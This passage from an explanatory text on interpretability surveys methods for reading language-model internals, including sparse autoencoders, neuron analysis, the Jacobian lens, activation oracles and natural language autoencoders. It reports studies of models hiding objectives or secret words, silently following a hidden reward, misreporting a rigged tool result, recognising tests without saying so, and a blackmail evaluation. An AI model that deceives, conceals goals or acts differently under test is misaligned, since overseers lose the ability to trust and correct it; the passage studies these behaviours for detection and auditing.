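In the three-number model, the autoencoder's dictionary might have an entry for deception, (1, 0, 0), and one for formality, (0, 1, 0). A formal, deceptive letter produces the activation (3, 4, 0). The autoencoder can copy this activation perfectly as 3 units of deception plus 4 of formality, with a penalty of 7λ. If the dictionary also had an entry for formal deception, (0.6, 0.8, 0), 5 units of that entry alone would give the same perfect copy with a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favours the extra entry, even if the model represents deception and formality separately.

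The deception feature no longer activates on the letter. This is feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one appears to cover. Someone monitoring the deception feature would see it respond to fibs and bluffs and might reasonably trust it, but it would miss every fraudulent prospectus. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces the general feature with several narrow ones, such as white lies, bluffing and fraud. These are all real kinds of deception, so the split isn't necessarily a mistake, but the number of concepts in the dictionary depends partly on the size the researcher chose.

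The features in a dictionary also depend on the random numbers that training starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of 131,000 entries on the same data from Llama 3 8B and found that only about 30% of the features were shared across different starting points. A sycophancy feature that appears in one dictionary but not another may still correspond to something in the model, but whether a single dictionary contains the feature is weak evidence about whether the model uses sycophancy as a unit.

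Autoencoders' copies of a model's activations also leave things out, which could include the representation behind the output in question. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) reports that replacing a model's activations at a single layer with copies from the best autoencoders of the time usually made its predictions only as good as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Many papers obscured this by reporting the change in loss, a measure of prediction error, on a linear scale. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 reflects a much larger drop in ability than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0.

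### Dictionaries against probes

If dictionary features were the model's own concepts, they should make good detectors, perhaps better than a probe, which can rely on quirks of its training texts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this in March 2025 by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The important comparison was on kinds of prompts missing from the training data, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), because a probe that relied on quirks should fail on them.

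Plain linear probes on the activations did very well there. Probes restricted to dictionary features did worse, and training the dictionaries specifically on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team found the features fairly helpful for spotting spurious patterns in a dataset, but concluded that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to transform the field and made research on them a lower priority. This was a step towards the pragmatic approach that Nanda, Engels and colleagues set out later that year.

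*AxBench*, a benchmark published in the same year, had similar results. It compared methods for detecting named concepts and for steering models with them. Difference of means was among the best methods for detection, while prompting worked best for steering. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive on either.

In both tests, the researchers started with a concept and labelled examples of it, which is when a dictionary is least needed. A probe can use the whole activation to fit the label, whereas some of that information is lost in a dictionary before anyone chooses a concept to look for. Neither result shows that dictionaries are poor at suggesting concepts that nobody had in mind.

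Later work has made dictionaries easier to obtain and focused more on this exploratory use. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing model features, now hosts ready-made dictionaries for open models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, so researchers often don't have to train their own. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), the company's researchers usually start from a transcript with worrying behaviour, look for features that were active in it, and only then use those features as probes on other transcripts or as parts of a larger explanation. The features often concern distress or evaluation awareness, the recognition that a situation is a test.

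Each token has its own set of active features, so even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of activations to search, and many of them concern syntax or particular words. Fellows at Anthropic therefore averaged the model's activations over each turn before training the dictionary. They compared this method with ordinary per-token training by training a dictionary each way on activations from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one test conversation, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the assistant wrongly answers 95. The most active per-token features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active turn-averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

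A judge model chose the turn-averaged features over ordinary features as the better full description of a turn 77% of the time. The averaged features were worse for identifying one turn among ten, with 74% accuracy against 95% for ordinary features, which often correspond to specific words in the text. For a trait that runs through a whole reply, the averaged features seem like the better starting point. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary and didn't compare the averaged features with a probe.

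### Whether the network's own neurons will do

A dictionary is worth using despite its defects only if the neurons it replaces are too tangled to read. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata disputed that they are in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the AI start-up Goodfire, helped produce the evidence that first persuaded researchers that neurons were tangled, and he now thinks they misread it.

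The original case came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, where one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers could interpret hardly any of the neurons in the network's last layer. They attributed this to superposition. If they were right, the mix of features a neuron responds to would be nearly arbitrary, and researchers would have to separate those features before studying the network.

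Cammarata attributes the apparent mixing of unrelated concepts in single neurons to weak tools for looking at neurons and to flaws in the architecture that overloaded the late layers. When he retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, with one neuron for cars where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons forces unrelated concepts together, which predicts the most mixing in the smallest networks. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of the debate, reports that the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape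 that cats and cars have in common.

For language models the evidence is less direct. A neuron in many current models can take positive or negative values, and Cammarata counts the two signs, or poles, separately. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. An automated project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes much of what still looks like a mixture to growth during training, in which a neuron that detects one thing starts to detect related things too. One neuron began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what qualifies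 as a single job.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in January, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to the essay with Cammarata among its authors, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) then tested the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the loss by 2.9%, so the model's performance depended mostly on the strongest 7.8%.

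AI agents also wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. A judge model could use these to tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which is easy to rule out if the description mentions, say, Colorado. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the missing neuron with these simulated values repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair at best. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

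A neuron can also seem to mix unrelated concepts more than it does because people describe it by what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matters for both a question about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, though the automated description of its activity doesn't mention the name. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

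### The replies

The critics mostly dispute how much follows from this. In the news summary, Chris Potts of Stanford calls the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Cammarata says that some readers have taken the claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

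Even if every neuron had a clear label, explaining a value-related output such as a refusal would still require showing how all the neurons involved produced it. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) kept only the strongest neurons for each token in 23 open models and counted how many were needed to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. With so many neurons involved, labeling them is only a small part of explaining an output, though the count doesn't show that they are hard to interpret, and few of the 286,000 may bear on any one answer.

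The same study found that the share Goodfire reported depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left out a group of neurons that is active for every token, and including it raises the share from about 8% to about 18% under their rule. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) objects that neurons that are easy to read on familiar documents may not be easy to read on jailbreaks, gibberish or patterns that a model has to pick up from the prompt. Since models often misbehave on unusual inputs, this objection matters more for safety than the exact percentage.

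The linear representation hypothesis and the search for directions would still be useful even if individual neurons were legible. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. If so, researchers who look for legible neurons and those who look for directions could both be partly right. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the network has neurons, and every layer shares it, so the pressure to pack concepts together is greatest there. Researchers also usually fit their probes for harmfulness or honesty to the residual stream. A harmfulness direction may be the sum of contributions from hundreds of legible neurons, none of which represents harmfulness on its own.

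Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that individual neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So neurons have the same weakness as dictionaries when the concept is known in advance. When it isn't, neurons have an advantage over dictionaries because they need no training and a given model has only one set of them. In the same study, neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. An auditor who finds a neuron that is unusually active when an agent misreports its work can then write contrasting texts for the concept it seems to represent and use them to fit a probe.

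## Reading an activation as words

A probe scores one concept chosen in advance, and a dictionary feature or a neuron is only as informative as its label. Other methods turn an activation directly into words. Some project it onto the model's vocabulary and list the highest-scoring tokens, while others train a second language model to describe it in sentences. Either approach can suggest an explanation for a refusal or a lie that researchers hadn't considered. Sentences can express far more than a list of tokens, but they are harder to trust because a language model can write a fluent description of something that isn't in the activation.

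### The logit lens

The unembedding matrix normally produces a model's logits after the last layer. The logit lens, a method the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist published in 2020, applies this matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, which gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

The logit lens works fairly well near the end of the network, because the remaining layers make only small changes to the activation. In earlier layers, the model may represent a concept along a different direction from the one the unembedding matrix uses, and later layers then convert one into the other. The logit lens skips that conversion, so its top tokens in early layers are often meaningless and sometimes wrong.

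Suppose a model's activations have two numbers and its vocabulary has three tokens, with unembedding vectors (1, 0) for "poison", (0, 1) for "garden" and (0.5, 0.5) for "the". A middle layer stores gardens in the first number and poison in the second, and later layers exchange the two. While the model reads a question about foxgloves, its activation at the middle layer is (1, 3), so it is representing poison more strongly than gardens. The logit lens reverses this order, giving "poison" a score of 1, "the" 2 and "garden" 3, which makes "garden" the top token with a probability of 67%.

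### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimate the conversion and apply it before the unembedding. Their Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, is based on a matrix of sensitivities, the Jacobian. It records how much each number in the final layer's vector changes when each number in the earlier activation changes slightly. The researchers compute it at many positions in a thousand prompts and take the average:

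J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final layer's vector at the same position or any later one. The readout is

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J_ℓ h))

where U is the unembedding matrix, norm is the model's last normalisation step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

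In the toy model, suppose the average covers two prompts. In one, the later layers double the second number and move it into first place, and move the first number into second place. In the other, they ignore the second number, perhaps because the text is about to change the subject. With a semicolon between rows, the two Jacobians and their average are

J₁ = [0 2; 1 0], J₂ = [0 0; 1 0], J = [0 1; 1 0]

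The average Jacobian turns (1, 3) into (3, 1). "Poison" now scores 3, "the" 2 and "garden" 1, so the lens correctly reads the activation as "poison". Normalisation would rescale the scores without reordering them. The second prompt's Jacobian alone would give (0, 1) and put "garden" first again. Averaging therefore shows what an activation tends to make the model write across many contexts, even if the model doesn't write it in some of them.

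Counting later positions matters too, because a model often computes something well before using it. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", for example, it retrieves "basketball" immediately, though it may not need the word for several sentences. Neel Nanda, who wrote *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026) at the company's invitation, notes that versions limited to the next token scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

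An older alternative, the tuned lens, learns a linear map for each layer by training it to match the model's final predictions. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip to the answer when a prompt requires an unspoken intermediate step. Nanda's explanation is that a map fitted to final outputs picks up everything that usually follows from a concept, including conclusions that later layers have not yet computed, whereas a Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that further processing. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) mathematically relates the averaged Jacobian to the best possible linear readout and shows that the two differ where activations are not normally distributed or the network is strongly nonlinear.

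In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the experiments, the readouts are noise for roughly the first third of the layers. They show abstract concepts in the middle layers and the next token in the last few. In one test, the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" at one depth and "seven" at a deeper one, though the model wrote neither.

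### Swapping a spider for an ant

A readable token could still be a by-product that the model doesn't use. To check, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each token has a lens vector, the direction in the activation that raises that token's score. The researchers measured how far the activation lay along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. This changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6.

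Across 50 prompts of this kind, swapping the intermediate concept for a random one from the same category produced the answer that matched the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then retrieves its number of legs. This is evidence against another explanation, that the vector for "spider" might contain some of the vector for "8", so that the swap changes the answer directly. Nanda finds the evidence convincing overall, though in his own team's work on another model the two swaps were about equally effective for some prompts.

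The lens can read only a small part of an activation. Gurnee and colleagues approximated activations as sums of about 25 lens vectors, the number they found meaningfully active at once, and these sums never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. But this small part has a disproportionate influence on what the model reports. The researchers took vectors for whole concepts, found without the lens, and split each into a readable part with 6–7% of its variance and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category and name it. Swapping the readable part for another item's put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

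Other behaviour doesn't depend on the representations the lens can read. When the model read a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish". When the researchers swapped this for "French", the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. In a well-practised refusal, "dangerous" might similarly appear in the readout without contributing to the refusal. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that sufficiently practised misbehaviour could also bypass the representations the lens reads.

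### The workspace claim

The researchers interpret these results through global workspace theory, an account of consciousness from neuroscience. The theory holds that the brain consists largely of specialised processes that work without awareness, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the representations they find with their lens play a similar role in language models. The model can report them, call them up when instructed, reason with them and use them for many different tasks. For example, the same swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about a country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps produced the correct answer for the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength.

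Removing the ten most active lens vectors at every position had little effect on the model's performance when it answered multiple-choice questions or judged whether a text was positive. It badly impaired performance on tasks that required steps the model did not write out, and the strongest version reduced accuracy on two-step factual questions to near zero. Performance on school-level maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the text then held what the model would otherwise have to keep in its activations.

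In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark but see important differences between the model and the brain. The brain sustains its workspace through feedback loops, which a single pass through a transformer lacks. The model also has no body and no lasting memory of events. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience, and an outside explainer, Hugging Face's *J-Space*, concludes that the results do not show whether it does.

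Explaining a model's output requires the more modest claim that models store intermediate results along directions that many parts of the network use. Nanda thinks the evidence for this is strong. He regards the lens as a useful approximation of this working memory, but sees no special reason to think it is the right one. He expects it to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there, so he would use it more to suggest hypotheses than to confirm them.

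His team reproduced several of the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, averaging over only 25 prompts. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* describes an attempt on much smaller models, in which the logit lens recovered the model's next token better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The Jacobian lens also did worse on tokens up to five places ahead, a test closer to its purpose than recovering the next token. A lack of data is an unlikely explanation, because the author, a self-described beginner, used 30 to 150 text sequences, and Anthropic found in its own tests that ten prompts worked almost as well as a thousand. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and models that small may do little multi-step reasoning for a better lens to find.

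It is less clear whether the lens beats a careful reading of the transcript. A commenter on Nanda's review used the lens to detect when a model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a method that only weighs the words in the text, but the difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance.

The lens also finds only concepts that have their own token. "Informed consent" and "conflict of interest" don't, so a model that refused a request because of either might show only fragments such as "consent" or "conflict". Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that carry more meaning, and Nanda's team saw one for "what does it mean" appear in Qwen after ambiguous sentences, such as a line that might be verse. Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies represent the same concept, but no single token would reveal it. *Verbalizing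 Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) works around this limit by generating candidate phrases, deriving a direction for each from its text, and comparing those directions with the activation.

### Asking a model about activations

Researchers have also trained language models to take activations as input, because a language model can produce phrases of any length. Pan and colleagues introduced one such method, LatentQA, in 2024. They record activations from conversations in which the assistant has hidden instructions, for example to talk like a pirate. They then train a second model, the decoder, to answer questions about those activations, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The correct answers come from the hidden instructions.

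Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the training to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a statement is true, and a task that needs no labels: predicting the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. The decoder, or oracle, starts as a copy of the model it will read. Its prompt contains a placeholder for each activation v, and at that position the researchers change the oracle's own early activation h to

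h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

This gives the added vector the same length as h, so activations of any size arrive on the same scale.

The main test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without writing it. The researchers took activations from prompts that didn't contain the word and asked the oracle to name it. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best previous method that reads a model's internals. It had not been trained on activations from any model with this extra training.

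An oracle that is right only a fifth of the time gives its wrong answers as confidently as its right ones. Karvonen and colleagues note that it isn't trained to express uncertainty. The oracle can also base its answer on the question alone. If someone asks whether a model is hiding something, for example, it may give a plausible "yes" without using the activation.

### Natural language autoencoders

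Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, need neither questions nor known answers. Like a sparse autoencoder, they compress an activation and try to recover it, but the compressed form is a few paragraphs of English. A verbaliser V turns an activation h into a description z, and a reconstructor R turns the description back into an activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer it has to reproduce. Training minimises the average squared error

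L = E‖h − R(z)‖², with z written by V(h)

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A value of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect copy.

This loss does not require the description to be true, or even readable. Without preparation, some early runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore first have Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a model would be processing at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the descriptions. This initial training gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

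The verbaliser and the reconstructor then train together. The verbaliser writes descriptions, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activations from them. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to small reconstruction errors, and a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its starting style. The FVE rises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The reconstructor is itself a language model, so given the description "a chronicle of a Korean royal court", it can fill in much that usually goes with such a text. An FVE of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that the description contains 70% of what the activation represents. It also isn't comparable with the 10% or less that lens vectors account for, because that figure involves no filling in.

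In one early success, the verbaliser helped explain why versions of Claude Opus 4.6 from partway through training sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case where the model replied in Russian, the verbaliser's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply, and even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the message. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In transcripts where the model switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, the descriptions also mentioned that language early and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they found such examples in the data. This is good evidence for the method because the confirmation came from the training data,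 not from more descriptions.

The method also helped explain a case that looked like dishonesty. Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a sum whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that answer. References to deception appeared only at the misreported number, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the conflict but not planned to deceive. A separate method that traces the influence of dictionary features supported the view that the model had calculated the answer early.

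### Editing a description to change the output

The reconstructor makes it possible to test whether a description captures something the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completes with a rhyme on "rabbit". At the end of that line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, the carrots to cheese and the word "habit" to "house", turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and took the difference:

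Δ = R(edited) − R(original)

Adding a multiple of Δ to the model's activation at that one position made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. The description may capture only part of the plan, or the model may also store the plan at other layers and positions.

Since the edit put "mouse" into the description, it might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in the descriptions. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steering with the difference made the model give odd numbers much more often, and this worked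 better than steering with a random vector. The edit named no number, so this is better evidence that the description had captured a reason for the choice. The behaviour itself depended on small details of the prompt, though, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Tests of unverbalised evaluation awareness

To find out whether Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from its responses in each transcript, generated a description for each token, and had a grader model check whether the description referred to a test. They counted Opus 4.6 as aware in a transcript if at least one description did.

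No one can directly observe whether a model recognises a test, so the researchers checked whether their measure responded to three changes that should affect it. First, they compared tests with real use. The measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions, both about designing tests. It exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. Second, they added or subtracted a direction for "this is a test" in the model's activations, and the measure rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried. Third, they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on every one, although several of the differences could have been due to chance.

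The percentages themselves mean little. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts with 50 descriptions each would count as aware (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049). Two positives in 50 transcripts are also compatible with a true rate of about 0.5% to 14%. The measure can also miss awareness. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it flagged fewer transcripts than a simple reading of the model's own text did. The researchers recommend it only for comparing conditions.

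### The auditing benchmark

In a more practical test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective. To succeed, the agent had to identify why the model behaved oddly, not just list its odd behaviours. Agents with the verbaliser could do this without the training data. Earlier tools had not reliably allowed that. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help, with or without the data.

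The verbaliser was less useful when agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained documents about the objective. Searching worked well there, and the verbaliser was almost a distraction. It didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found. The choice of layer also mattered, because a verbaliser trained on a later layer mentioned individual behaviours but not the objective that connected them. Each description runs to about 500 tokens, so reading one for every token becomes impractical beyond roughly ten thousand tokens, and someone has to choose which tokens to examine.

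### Confabulated descriptions

The descriptions also contain many false details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser for Opus 4.6 named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and that most false claims were at least related to the text. Claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and distrust individual details.

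*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured confabulation in the four verbalisers that Anthropic released for open models. A judge model split each description into separate claims and compared them with the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. The descriptions were still informative enough that another model, given only the description, could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

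A description of an activation can help a reader predict what kind of text comes next even when its details are wrong. In one example, the source text stated that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the singer's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the text was giving someone's real name, but it gave three different names, all wrong.

A claim that the text doesn't support may still be true of the activation. If a model detects that it is being tested and the prompt never mentions a test, a correct description of this would count as unsupported. The figures therefore don't measure the share of claims that are false about the model's internal state. But most of the claims that someone can check fail the check, which is a reason to doubt the claims that nobody can check.

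More training doesn't solve the problem of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. When Lek and colleagues trained new verbalisers for three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased. This can happen because the training rewards reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that successful reconstruction shows that a description is enough to identify an activation, not that the description is correct. Similarly, "the Danish dentist upstairs" can direct a visitor to the right flat even if the dentist is Norwegian.

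In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested how much reconstruction depends on individual claims in the descriptions, using a verbaliser that Anthropic had released for Qwen 2.5 7B. Replacing 1,517 claims with false alternatives, one at a time, made the reconstruction noticeably worse in only about 2% of cases. The true share is probably higher, because a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Rewording the descriptions had little effect on the reconstruction, but hiding their content words ruined it, so reconstruction seems to depend on the gist. Many of the specific facts were largely missing from the activations. The verbaliser had learned its style from summaries full of names and quotations, which may be why it supplies such details even when the activation contains none.

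Worse, the verbaliser and reconstructor may develop a private code, in which a false word reliably stands for something else. This happened in all five of Dingeto's standard training runs on small synthetic models. When Dingeto gave the descriptions to a separately trained reconstructor, the true claims still helped reconstruction, but the coded words largely did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of codes in their verbalisers, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly. But these checks could miss a code in which "mirror" stood for "lamp", because a paraphrase or translation would still mention a mirror.

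Lek and colleagues propose changing the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but the average of east and west is zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before and the verbaliser gets no reward. Their method, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation. If the copy points north-east, the reconstructor can use "east or west" to infer that the answer is east, and the verbaliser is rewarded. The new descriptions kept most of the gains in usefulness, with a smaller rise in unsupported claims and fewer writing faults. Dingeto instead trains the model under study so that chosen facts remain readable by a linear probe, which can then be used to check the description's claims. This worked on a small language model, but only for facts chosen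 in advance.

### Whether descriptions reveal more than the text

Even a true description of an activation may contain only what a reader could have inferred from the prompt. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined tests that earlier work had used to show that decoders like those of LatentQA can read activations. The tests asked for facts such as a country's currency. With Llama 3.1 8B, the trained decoder answered 64% correctly, and the same model got the same score when given only the text and the question. The activations preserve enough of the prompt for a decoder to recover the text and then answer from its own knowledge.

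To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people with invented nationalities and favourite foods, and taught these facts only to the model under study. The decoder answered none of the questions correctly. In the reverse experiment, they taught the facts only to the decoder, so the activations couldn't contain them. The decoder still gave the invented facts as answers between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these would be lucky guesses, since each question had ten possible answers or fewer, but even those drew on what the decoder had learned. A verbaliser trained on a lot of text about deceptive AI could similarly describe deception that is absent from the activation.

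Later methods do better on tests of this kind. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles, which had broader training, recovered about 14% of such facts from open models and 35% from Claude Haiku 3.5 when the prompt contained only the person's name. The models with secret words allow a cleaner comparison. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the same text to three models with different secrets, and the descriptions of their activations yielded three different answers, so the difference must have come from the models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the version with the secret word and recovered the word for most of the models.

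So descriptions can convey information that isn't in the text, at least when training has implanted one narrow secret. But that secret may be unusually easy to read because, as Nanda warns, such training can leave a model representing the topic all the time. Ordinary values and motives are unlikely to be as easy to read.

The same doubt applies to evaluation awareness, because the verbaliser for Opus 4.6 is a copy of Opus 4.6. If an activation conveys only that an assistant has found compromising emails about the engineer who plans to replace it, the verbaliser might infer that this is a typical safety test even if the model under study had not represented it as one. More realistic prompts and transcripts from real use would both reduce such mentions, whether the inference came from the verbaliser or the model under study. The steering experiment is the most informative of the three tests,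 because subtracting the model's own direction for being tested also reduced the mentions.

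## Tracing an output back through the network's steps

Probes, dictionary features and verbal descriptions show what a model represents at one layer and one token. To explain a refusal, a researcher also has to follow that representation to the output, such as the "I" that starts "I can't help with that". Direct logit attribution covers only the last step, by measuring how much each component added to the output token's score. Attribution graphs also cover the earlier steps, but they trace them in an imitation of the network.

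### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution relies on the fact that a logit difference splits into one term per component. A component that added the vector c to the residual stream contributed

(u_I − u_Sure) · c

to the difference between "I" and "Sure", where u_I and u_Sure are the two tokens' unembedding vectors.

Suppose only three components affect the result. An attention head adds 1.2, a middle MLP block subtracts 0.3 and a late MLP block adds 0.6. The total is 1.5, so "I" is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as probable as "Sure". Most of the total seems to come from the head. Without it, the total would apparently drop to 0.3, and the model would still lean slightly towards refusing.

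That prediction may be wrong, because the late block computes its output from a stream that already includes the head's output. If the head brings forward the word "explosive" and the late block responds only to that word, removing the head also removes the late block's +0.6. The total becomes −0.3, which favours "Sure". The head's full effect is therefore 1.8, but direct attribution misses the 0.6 that passes through the late block. The full effect can also be smaller than the direct one, if another head compensates when the first is removed.

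Direct attribution gives a component a score of zero if its output doesn't favour either token, even if every later step depends on it. An early component that detects that a request is dangerous may well score zero, so the method tends to give higher scores to the late components that turn a decision into a word. Even a small network has many indirect routes from a component to the output. *MechRL* (2026) counts roughly 32,000 links among the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small.

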